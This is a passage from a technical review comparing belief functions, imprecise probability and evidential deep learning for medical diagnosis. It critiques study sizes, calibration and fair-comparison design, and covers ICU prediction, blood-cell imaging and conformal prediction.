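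The new program correctly diagnosed about nine more patients than naive Bayes. The results for individual diseases imply that only one of the two programs was correct for more than 80 patients, so a net lead of nine could easily be due to chance. The new program's higher average accuracy across diseases is a better argument for it, because a specialist who sees rare diseases may not want a method that mostly names the most common one.

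Paul and colleagues say that Dempster–Shafer theory avoids having to estimate prior probabilities. Nobody has to enter base rates separately, but the program still uses them, because a rule's confidence reflects how common the disease was among past patients. Paul and colleagues also reasonably criticise naive Bayes for arbitrarily adding 1 to every count to avoid probabilities of 0, but they could easily have tried a few smaller numbers, which might have improved its results.

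The clinicians who referred these patients had diagnosed 39.7% of cases correctly. Paul and colleagues concede that their program had an advantage, because it chose among six diseases while clinicians typically consider about 20. The clinicians may also have referred many of these patients because they were unsure. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of Dempster–Shafer theory from that of the search for rules. A simple vote among the same rules might have done as well.

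### Eye diseases

Kurniawan, Nazri and colleagues (2020) compared a Bayesian network with Dempster–Shafer theory in *BAYESIAN NETWORK AND DEMPSTER-SHAFER THEORY FOR EARLY DIAGNOSIS OF EYE DISEASES*. They built an expert system for six eye diseases and 20 symptoms, using patient files and the knowledge of ophthalmologists in the Indonesian province of Riau. They ran both methods on only ten cases and compared the results with a human expert's diagnosis, and the Bayesian network was more accurate.

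With ten cases, each patient changes a method's measured accuracy by 10 percentage points. For the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the network would have to be right in at least six cases where Dempster–Shafer theory was wrong, and never the reverse. Wardhani and Kurniawan's earlier *Analisis Perbandingan Metode Bayesian Network dan Dempster-Shafer* (2012) found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods for eye diseases. Together, the two studies give little reason to prefer either method.

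Tests of single systems have similar problems. *Sistem Pakar Diagnosis Penyakit Mata Menggunakan Metode Dempster-Shafer* reports that a program covering 16 eye diseases and 43 symptoms correctly diagnosed 18 of 20 cases (90%). With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the 20 cases cover all 16 diseases, most diseases appear only once.

### Dementia and the patients left undecided

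Credal classifiers raise a different problem because they can name several diagnoses. In *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier*, Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini (2003) applied Zaffalon's classifier to results from the Cognitive Drug Research system, a set of computerised tests widely used in dementia research. Much of the data was missing. The classifier's predictions were up to 95% correct, and it was also very effective at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies, another common form of dementia.

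A credal classifier's accuracy on the patients to whom it gives a single diagnosis shouldn't be compared directly with the overall accuracy of a program that always names one disease. Suppose a credal classifier gives a single diagnosis for 60 of 100 patients and is right about 57 of them, or 95%. Naive Bayes will normally name the same diseases for those 60, because a credal classifier gives a single diagnosis only when every starting assumption in its credal set leads to it. If naive Bayes is also right about 24 of the other 40 patients, its overall accuracy is 81%. The credal classifier's figure is 14 points higher, even though both methods gave the same diagnoses for the 60 patients it covers.

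The credal classifier's contribution is to pick out the 40 doubtful patients. This is useful if naive Bayes is much less accurate on them than on the others, as it is in this example (60% against 95%). In extensive tests on general data sets, Corani and Zaffalon also found that naive Bayes was considerably less accurate on the cases their classifier left undecided, and that the two methods did equally well on the rest.

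On the photographs described earlier, a warning based on low probability under naive Bayes would have missed half of the cases that the credal classifier left undecided. The two approaches agreed more closely on SPECT, a data set of about 300 heart scans that de Campos and colleagues also used. There, naive Bayes was almost guessing when it gave its answer a probability below 75%. The credal classifier left all of those cases undecided, and a 75% threshold would have caught them too. But the credal classifier also flagged some scans on which naive Bayes was confident but unreliable. In a set of 4,600 emails, the classification of about half of the messages with a probability below 55% didn't depend on the starting assumptions. The two warnings therefore flag overlapping but different sets of cases. Judging the credal classifier's warning in dementia would require letting naive Bayes flag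 the same number of patients and comparing the errors on the rest.

### Decision trees for noisy records

Credal sets can also help a program learn from unreliable records, even if it names only one disease in the end. An ordinary *decision tree* sorts patients by a series of questions, each chosen to separate the diagnoses as well as possible. If a question isolates three patients who all have the disease, the tree puts the probability of disease in that group at 1. With s = 1, Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives an interval of 0.75 to 1 instead. A *credal decision tree* uses the most uncertain probability in the interval, here 0.75. For 300 patients who all have the disease, it would use 0.997. The credal tree is therefore less likely to add a question that isolates only three patients, whose records may be wrong.

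Alizadehsani and colleagues summarise a 2016 study by Mahmoud that compared credal trees with single ordinary trees and with groups of trees, using medical data on thrombosis, heart disease, irregular heartbeat and an underactive thyroid. The credal trees did best when the data were noisy.

Credal trees are a plausible use of imprecise probability, and because they give a single diagnosis, the physician doesn't have to decide what to do with an interval. But they support a narrower claim than the dementia study does. The intervals make the tree more cautious about small groups, which other methods also aim to do, such as cutting back branches that rest on few patients. The physician also can't see how much evidence is behind the diagnosis.

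### How often have researchers used these methods?

The tables in the review by Alizadehsani and colleagues list 18 of its 165 papers under Dempster–Shafer theory (11%) and 10 under imprecise probability (6%). Because the reviewers searched for both methods by name, their true share of medical research on uncertainty must be much smaller. The tables also list only 18 papers on Bayesian inference, which the reviewers describe as the most widely used method, so the counts don't measure how popular the methods are relative to each other.

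Of the 28 papers, 18 are on Dempster–Shafer theory, and at least seven of those are about subjects other than diagnosis. Two are about recognising emotions, two about dividing brain scans into regions, and the others about brain–computer interfaces, colour perception and drug interactions. Several of the rest are the fuzzy soft set papers described earlier, which give worked examples rather than tests on patients.

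The list for imprecise probability is even less reliable. The reviewers' descriptions suggest that three of its ten papers use other methods. One uses neutrosophic sets, a relative of fuzzy sets with separate degrees for truth, falsity and indeterminacy. Another uses fuzzy matrices, and a third combines fuzzy logic with semiotics, the study of signs, to interpret imprecise medical data. The descriptions of three more, on chemotherapy, depression and forensic medicine, don't mention imprecise probabilities. Of the remaining four, one is about medicinal plants in Africa and another is about approximating imprecise probabilities in general. Only the last two clearly apply imprecise probability to diagnosis. They are Mahmoud's study of decision trees and a 2000 paper by Coletti and Scozzafava on keeping imprecise probabilities consistent.

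The review's tables also omit the relevant studies on dementia and bone diseases, so the count is wrong in both directions. Even so, only a handful of studies appear to have tested these methods against a Bayesian one on real patients.

### What would a fair comparison hold constant?

The four studies of belief functions in the table all lack something that a convincing comparison would need.

| Study | Cases tested | Source of the numbers | Bayesian competitor | Standard for the right answer |
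|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 24 | One expert | Simple Bayes | The same expert's probabilities |
| Dogs with liver disease | 40 or fewer | Past cases, one expert or both | None | Biopsy or post-mortem |
| Bone diseases | 283 | Past cases | Naive Bayes | Panel of experts |
| Eye diseases (2020) | 10 | Patient files and experts | Bayesian network | Human expert |

The methods should be compared on the same incomplete information. When the probabilities are complete, as in Pathfinder, a correct belief-function calculation gives the same result as a Bayesian one, so there is nothing to compare. A better experiment would hide part of the data, for example by giving each method only 20 past patients per disease, or a base rate known only to lie between 1% and 5%. The Bayesian method could put a distribution on the unknown numbers, while belief functions used masses and imprecise probability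 used intervals. Researchers could then vary how much information is missing and see whether the results diverge.

Comparison studies should change only one part of the program at a time, for example by keeping the bone disease program's rules and replacing the masses with likelihood ratios. Pathfinder's developers merged closely related findings into one before the test, which was a good way to limit double counting and gave all three methods the same list to work from. Without this step, a comparison may mostly measure which method is least affected by double counting.

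Alizadehsani and colleagues describe a 2006 breast cancer study in which Raza and colleagues used Dempster–Shafer theory to combine results from cell samples with results from gene activity in the blood, and reported better detection. But two sources of evidence often do better than one under any sensible rule. To show that Dempster–Shafer theory itself improves detection, a study would need to compare it with a Bayesian combination of the same two results.

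If one program may name several diseases, the other should be allowed to as well. For instance, a Bayesian program could list the most probable diseases until their probabilities add up to 90%. Researchers also need to decide in advance how much credit to give a correct pair of diagnoses, since this can determine which program scores higher.

A method's settings need to be chosen using different patients from those used to evaluate it. The liver fibrosis and ulcer surgery studies described earlier used the same patients for both. Ideally, the patients used for evaluation come from another hospital, where physicians may order tests for different reasons.

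Detecting a small difference in accuracy also takes many patients. Suppose one program is 5 percentage points more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right for 20% of patients. A study would need about 625 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each of the four studies had fewer than half that many. To study that many patients with a rare disease, several hospitals would have to pool their records, as the European bone disease network did.

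Accuracy alone doesn't measure how well these methods serve their main purpose, which is to show physicians how much is unknown. None of the four studies followed what physicians did with a program's output. A trial could give some physicians a single probability and others an interval or a list of diseases, calculated from the same records, for comparable patients. It could then count the extra tests, delays, unnecessary treatments and missed serious diseases in each group. These counts would help show whether an interval led to useful tests or only to more testing, even if the most probable diagnosis never changed.

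## What do belief functions and credal sets add to neural networks in medicine?

Most neural networks that analyze medical images or records give each diagnosis a single score. Belief functions let a network leave some belief mass uncommitted to any particular diagnosis, which can help it detect images unlike those it was trained on. But in evidential deep learning, a popular way of doing this, the uncommitted mass depends heavily on a setting the programmer chooses, and the mass does not necessarily shrink as the training data includes more patients.

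### What a network's score leaves out

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program tunes until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The last step is usually *softmax*, which turns one raw number per diagnosis into scores that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of 67%, 24% and 9%.

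Softmax keeps only the differences between a network's raw numbers, so −8, −9 and −10 give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1. If low raw numbers meant that nothing in the image looked familiar, softmax would discard that information. A network trained on blood cells must also divide 100% among the types of blood cell, even if the image shows a kidney.

In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1 and had a neural network classify it, though the network had not learned to handle rotation. It classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, and gave these wrong answers quite high scores.

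Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve this. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* points out that temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, applies the same correction to every case. It can make the scores match the observed frequencies on average, but it doesn't identify which patient is unlike the others.

### Evidence instead of scores

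In *evidential deep learning*, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each of K diagnoses, which can be 0 but not negative. If the evidence for diagnosis k is e_k, then the belief b_k in that diagnosis and the uncommitted mass u are

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = K + \sum_k e_k$$

The table shows three cases with three diagnoses. The pignistic method produces the probabilities in the last column by dividing the uncommitted mass equally among the diagnoses.

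| Evidence | S | Belief | Uncommitted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 33% each |
| 6, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 70%, 20%, 10% |
| 60, 10, 0 | 73 | 0.82, 0.14, 0 | 0.04 | 84%, 15%, 1% |

A Bayesian can reach the same probabilities with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution to more than two diagnoses. Someone who starts with a flat distribution and then sees six patients with the first disease and one with the second also estimates 70%, 20% and 10%. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, with s set to 3, gives the same interval for the first disease, 0.6 to 0.9, from those seven patients.

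Walley kept s fixed, whereas evidential deep learning usually sets it to the number of diagnoses, K. Suppose a programmer splits the third disease into eight subtypes and the network finds no evidence for any of them. K rises from 3 to 10, the uncommitted mass rises from 0.3 to 0.59, and the belief in the first disease falls from 0.6 to 0.35. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) proposes a version that makes s adjustable.

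These networks also use only a small part of Dempster–Shafer theory. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which applies belief functions to mental health prediction, notes that programs commonly restrict the masses to single classes and the whole frame. Sulc imposes the same restriction because it reduces the number of masses for K classes from 2ᴷ to K + 1. But such a network can't assign a mass of 0.6 to "hepatitis or cirrhosis", and the ability to do so was one of Gordon and Shortliffe's main reasons for using belief functions in medicine.

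### Where does the evidence come from?

The evidence in Walley's model is a count of patients, whereas evidential deep learning trains a network to output the evidence. The training labels give each patient's disease but not how much evidence there is.

Sensoy and colleagues train the network to minimise

$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k (1-\hat p_k)}{S+1} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

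where y_k is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others, and p̂_k is the probability in the last column of the table. The penalty discourages evidence for wrong diagnoses, and λ controls its strength.

When a network assigns evidence of 6, 1 and 0 to three diagnoses and the first is correct, the loss before the penalty is 0.18. Raising the 6 to 60 reduces this loss to 0.005 and leaves the penalty unchanged. Training therefore encourages the network to produce more and more evidence for the correct diagnosis, whether or not the training data justify it.

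### Does more data reduce the uncommitted mass?

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) worked out what several versions of evidential deep learning would learn from unlimited data. For a common group of loss functions, the ideal evidence for each diagnosis is its true probability divided by λ.

Suppose that, among patients with certain findings, 70% have the first disease, 20% the second and 10% the third. If λ is 0.1, the ideal evidence is 7, 2 and 1, and the uncommitted mass is 3/13, or 0.23. If λ is 0.01, the ideal evidence is 70, 20 and 10, and the uncommitted mass is 0.03. The programmer chooses λ, and the formula does not include the number of patients. The original loss function also has a fixed target, although no simple formula describes that target.

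Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on samples of different sizes. With more data, the networks became more accurate, but their estimates of epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. This is a serious failure for a method meant to show how much is unknown, because the estimates should be lower for a network trained on 10,000 patients than for one trained on 100.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the uncertainty reported by evidential networks with a reference. They simulated a yes-or-no outcome whose true probability varied between 50% and 90%, drew 100 training sets and trained an ordinary network on each. The spread of the 100 predictions served as the reference because it showed how much the result depended on which cases happened to be in the training data. They then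 checked whether evidential networks, each trained on only one training set, reported a similar spread.

The networks' spreads did not match the reference with 100, 500 or 1,000 training cases. Without a penalty, one type of loss function produced almost no spread, and another gave very different spreads when the researchers retrained the network on the same data. A penalty made the results more stable, but the spread still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues compare the penalty's strength to an "uncertainty budget" that the programmer sets in advance.

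Evidence of 1 for and 1 against a disease gives a probability of 50%, and so does evidence of 5,000 for and 5,000 against. A loss function that depends only on this probability is the same in both cases, so training leaves the amount of evidence arbitrary. If the loss function also penalises spread around this probability, as Sensoy's does, it is lower for the larger amount of evidence, even when the data are scarce.

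Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, had already argued that the proposed loss functions don't encourage faithful reports of uncertainty. Shen and colleagues found an error in that paper's proofs but reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs and colleagues extended the argument and concluded that no loss function seems to encourage faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty as proper scores do for probabilities. This resembles the earlier result that no real-valued score is strictly proper for interval forecasts.

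The critics accept that the method can still rank cases. An image with more uncommitted mass than another may well be less familiar, even if neither figure means much by itself. Shen and colleagues therefore regard evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In their tests on photographs, detection generally improved with smaller values of λ, which also lower the reported uncertainty about familiar images.

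### A test on blood cells

Evidential networks can fail badly on medical images, even as detectors. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained networks on BloodMNIST, a set of 17,092 microscope images of eight types of normal blood cell. They then tested whether the networks were more uncertain about images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs than about images of blood cells.

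The table's last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen blood cell image, averaged over the three sets of unfamiliar images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Blood cells classified correctly | Unfamiliar images ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 43.7% |
| Five networks combined | 90.2% | 51.7% |
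| Original evidential method | 82.7% | 29.9% |
| Re-EDL (adjustable s) | 86.0% | 56.6% |
| NatPN (estimates how common similar images are) | 89.2% | 64.8% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 89.7% | 75.3% |

The original evidential method did much worse than guessing. It scored 15% for abdominal organs, which means it was usually more confident about an abdominal scan than about a blood cell. The same method scored 82% on everyday photographs, so success on standard photographs is weak evidence that a method will work on medical images.

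Tang and colleagues think staining and other irrelevant features of medical images produce large numbers inside the network, which it converts into large amounts of evidence. Their version penalises evidence for every diagnosis, including the correct one. It also limits the amount of evidence by comparing the direction of an image's features, ignoring their size, with a typical pattern for each diagnosis.

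The improvement is large, but the test is easy in one respect. A blood laboratory is unlikely to receive an abdominal scan by mistake, and an abnormal blood cell of a type missing from the training data would be a more realistic and probably harder test. The images were also only 28 by 28 pixels, and these results don't show whether the networks' probabilities were calibrated.

*Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* studies a more clinical problem, classifying leukaemia images, including corrupted ones. It reports the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) as well as calibration error, because calibration error can change with how researchers group predictions. An earlier study that used the same external set of 3,242 images warned that the images lack information about individual patients. Several images from one patient could therefore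 count as separate cases.

### Repairs and the dispute in 2026

Several methods address parts of the problem. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) found that a network can't learn from training cases for which it produces no evidence. They added a term to the loss function to prevent this. The term can improve accuracy, but it doesn't make the evidence a count of patients.

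Shen and colleagues propose a more fundamental fix, which is to train many networks on different random parts of the data and then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their experiments, this uncertainty did fall as the data increased, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong answers. But it requires training many networks, so it loses much of evidential deep learning's original advantage of needing only one.

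Defenders have responded by reinterpreting the uncommitted mass. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that the method doesn't reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero, even with endless data. They argue that the uncommitted mass measures "distributional" uncertainty, the spread of possible probabilities for one input when the network's weights are treated as known. As they corrupted photographs more severely, the uncommitted mass rose along with two standard measures of that spread, whereas disagreement between several networks followed a different pattern.

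This defence is consistent, but it treats the weights as known. The uncertainty therefore leaves out what matters most here, the possibility that a different sample of patients would have led to different weights. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper about web searches, uses evidential deep learning despite the criticism and describes it as a heuristic. By 2026, then, the two sides largely agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether a useful ranking should be called a measure of ignorance.

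### Distance from known cases

Denœux's evidential network of 2000 takes a different approach, which ties the uncommitted mass to how far a patient is from known cases. The network learns a number of *prototypes*, which are typical patients described by their features. If a new patient is at distance d from a prototype, that prototype supports its own diagnoses with a total mass of

$$s = \beta e^{-\gamma d^2}$$

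and leaves 1 − s on the whole frame. Training sets β, which is the largest mass the prototype can give, and γ, which determines how quickly its support fades with distance. Dempster's rule then combines the masses from all the prototypes.

Suppose one prototype has disease A and another has disease B, with β = 0.9 and γ = 1 for both. For a patient at distance 0.5 from the first and 1 from the second, the first prototype gives a mass of 0.70 to A and the second gives 0.33 to B. Combining them gives 0.61 to A, 0.13 to B and 0.26 to the frame. A patient at distance 3 from both would have more than 0.999 on the frame.

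Distance from the prototypes is a better reason for leaving mass uncommitted than a penalty in a loss function. But the distances are usually computed on features that another network has extracted, and that network might place a strange image close to a prototype. The uncommitted mass also doesn't depend directly on how many patients a prototype represents. And if training produces two nearly identical prototypes, Dempster's rule counts the same evidence twice.

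### Combining scans

*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that combines different types of scan to outline tumours. One data set had PET and CT scans of patients with lymphoma, and the other had several kinds of MRI scan of brain tumours. A separate network turned each type of scan into masses. The program discounted these masses using reliabilities learned from the training images, and then combined them.

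Each type of scan had a different reliability for each class of tissue. Suppose a PET scan gives lymphoma a plausibility of 0.1 at some point in the body, but the scan's reliability for lymphoma is only 0.6. Discounting raises the plausibility to

$$1 - 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

so that another scan can still show that the tissue is lymphoma. If the PET scan's reliability for healthy tissue were 0.95, its evidence about healthy tissue would change very little.

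Huang and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of the outlines and gave some insight into what each type of scan contributed. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023), a related thesis, describes the approach as the first use of this kind of discounting to combine deep neural networks. Learning the reliabilities from labelled images is an advance over guessing a discount of 10%. However, the learned reliabilities reflect the scanners and patients in the training data, so a hospital with different equipment would need to check them again.

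Other programs combine sources that are very unlikely to be independent. *A Hybrid Framework Bridging CNN and ViT based on Theory of Evidence* (2025) grades diabetic eye disease by combining evidence from several stages of image networks. All the stages process the same photograph, so a shadow on it could cause errors in several of them at once.

Some papers use the name of Dempster–Shafer theory but only combine ordinary probabilities. *An innovative framework based on GMV-ALFF multi-modal MRI and Gaussian data augmentation* classifies psychiatric disorders from two kinds of brain-scan data. Its "D-S fusion" multiplies the class probabilities from two networks and rescales them. All the mass goes to individual classes, so the method can't represent ignorance. With two classes, two outputs of 70% become 84%, even if both networks made the same mistake. If each output already reflects the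 base rate, multiplying them counts it twice.

### Intensive care

Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction*, tested Denœux's network on a much larger scale, predicting which intensive care patients would die in hospital and which would stay in intensive care for more than a week. Their main data set, MIMIC-III, covered about 38,500 patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 11.8% died. A second set came from a hospital in Sichuan, China.

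One network processed 37 items from each patient's records, such as age, laboratory results and treatments. A language model processed the notes staff wrote in the first 24 hours. The program used 20 prototypes to turn each network's output into masses, then combined the two results by Dempster's rule, without learned reliabilities. The main comparison model joined the features from the records and notes and passed them to an ordinary network.

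The table compares the two programs' predictions of death in MIMIC-III. Both programs used the same language model. The first row gives the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

| | Ordinary network | Belief functions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ranked correctly | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Deaths flagged in advance | 79% | 74% |
| Survivors flagged by mistake | 26% | 21% |
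| Flagged patients who died | 29% | 32% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.140 |

Both programs ranked patients better than APACHE III (78%) and SOFA (65%), two scoring systems that hospitals use. The difference between the programs is small. Among 1,000 patients, the belief-function program would raise about 46 fewer false alarms but miss about six more deaths. Ruan and colleagues emphasise the false alarms, but the ordinary network could also have reduced them with a higher threshold.

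They also report that the best belief-function version had a Brier score of 0.134, 18% lower than the best rival's, and present this as greater reliability. But giving every patient the same 11.8% risk would score 0.104, which is better than either. For long stays, the best belief-function version scored 0.167, compared with 0.117 for giving every patient the average risk.

Both programs probably overestimated the risk of death because Ruan and colleagues gave deaths, which are rare, more weight in training. This weighting makes a network behave as if deaths were more common. If deaths and survivals had equal total weight, an output of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 12%. The belief-function program may have scored better mainly because it overestimated the risk less. A fairer test of calibration would have corrected both programs for the true base rate, which was known.

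Ruan and colleagues also compared Dempster's rule with joining the sources, averaging them and learning how much attention to give each one. Dempster's rule generally did better, and it worked best with two sources, the records and the notes. Dividing these into smaller parts, such as laboratory results, treatments and different types of note, made the Brier score worse. Ruan and colleagues found that many of these parts were related, so double counting is a plausible explanation.

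All these measures use the pignistic probabilities. They don't show whether predictions were least reliable for patients with a large uncommitted mass. A physician would need to know this to use that mass as a warning.

### Networks for sets of diagnoses

Random-set networks restore the ability to put mass on a group of diagnoses. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) describes networks with outputs for sets of classes as well as single classes. There can be too many sets to give each one an output, so a "budgeting" step selects some of them.

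*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on these networks, explains how to train them. Each case is labelled with a list of beliefs, one for each set of diagnoses. For a patient with hepatitis, the correct output is 1 for every set that includes hepatitis and 0 for every other set. If the network gives a new patient a belief of 0.3 in hepatitis, 0.2 in cirrhosis and 0.9 in "hepatitis or cirrhosis", the mass on the pair is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4.

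It's less clear what the 0.4 measures. Every training label names a single disease, so no label puts mass on a pair. If the loss function rewards an accurate probability for each set separately, the best output for a pair is the sum of the outputs for its members, which leaves no mass on the pair itself. Mass on pairs would then show how far the network is from fitting the probabilities perfectly. This might be a useful warning, but it differs from evidence that supports two diseases without distinguishing them. The thesis also excludes the empty set, because the network has no examples to teach it that none of the listed classes applies.

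*Credal networks* output a set of probability distributions. A simple way to build one is to train several networks and keep the range of their predicted probabilities. If three networks estimate a patient's probability of cancer at 20%, 35% and 60%, the interval is 20% to 60%. This interval depends on the number of networks and how they differ, and it may not contain the true probability.

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, cited in *probly* (2026), add conformal prediction (explained below) to provide a guarantee. Their method needs training cases labelled with probabilities instead of single diagnoses. A hospital might approximate these probabilities by asking several specialists to read each scan, but their votes would show how often specialists disagree, not how often patients have the disease.

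### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and conformal prediction

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. If they disagree about a patient, the diagnosis is doubtful. Comparing networks this way doesn't require belief functions, but five networks take about five times the computation of one. Agreement can also be misleading. In the blood-cell test, the ensemble classified the most cells correctly but was hardly better than chance at recognising which images were unfamiliar.

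A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. This directly represents the uncertainty that evidential deep learning leaves out, and more data should narrow the distribution. Calculating the distribution exactly is impossible for large networks, so programmers use approximations, whose quality matters as much as the theory. *Monte Carlo dropout*, for example, repeats the prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) examined whether uncertainty falls with more data, as it should, and found inconsistencies in experiments with ensembles and dropout as well as evidential deep learning.

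*Conformal prediction* can turn the scores of any network into a set of diagnoses. Suppose a hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data and wants its sets to include the right disease 90% of the time. For each patient, the program subtracts the score of the correct disease from 1. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results. If this is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every disease with a score of at least 0.15. Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give a set of two diseases.

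On average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right diagnosis if the new patients come from the same population as the 99. The network's scores don't have to be calibrated, and no prior is needed. None of the belief-function networks described here has a comparable guarantee.

But the guarantee is only an average over all patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare cancer, and the sets include it for only 20 of them. If the sets are right for 880 of the other 950 patients, the overall coverage is still 90%. The hospital could calibrate the sets separately for each disease, but it would then need enough past patients with the rare cancer. The guarantee also fails if a new hospital has different base rates. And a set of two diseases doesn't show whether the patient is a typical case that is hard to diagnose or unlike anyone in the records.

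Conformal prediction is the stronger choice for a hospital that mainly wants a reliable list of possible diagnoses. Distance-based networks are instead useful for detecting patients who differ from those in the training data. The two methods can be combined by using conformal prediction to calibrate the scores of a belief-function network.

### Language models

The intensive care study also tested belief functions with three versions of BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns text into numbers and is far weaker than current systems. With the best version for this task, the program ranked 73% of pairs of patients correctly from the notes alone, 84% from the records alone, and 85% from both. The notes therefore added little to the records, whichever way the program combined them.

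Researchers have also begun to apply belief functions to large language models. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) reports that Mubashar and colleagues adapted random-set networks to them. This approach could suit diagnosis, because a language model's answers vary in specificity. Suppose someone asks a model about the same patient ten times, and it answers "hepatitis" four times, "viral hepatitis" three times and "gallstones" three times. Treating each answer's share of the ten as its mass gives viral hepatitis a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.7, without dividing the four "hepatitis" answers among the types of hepatitis.

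These masses would measure how consistently the model answers, which can be very different from how much it knows. In the test by Rodman and colleagues, GPT-4's repeated estimates for a positive stress test agreed closely but were far too high. A belief function built from those estimates would have left almost no mass uncommitted.
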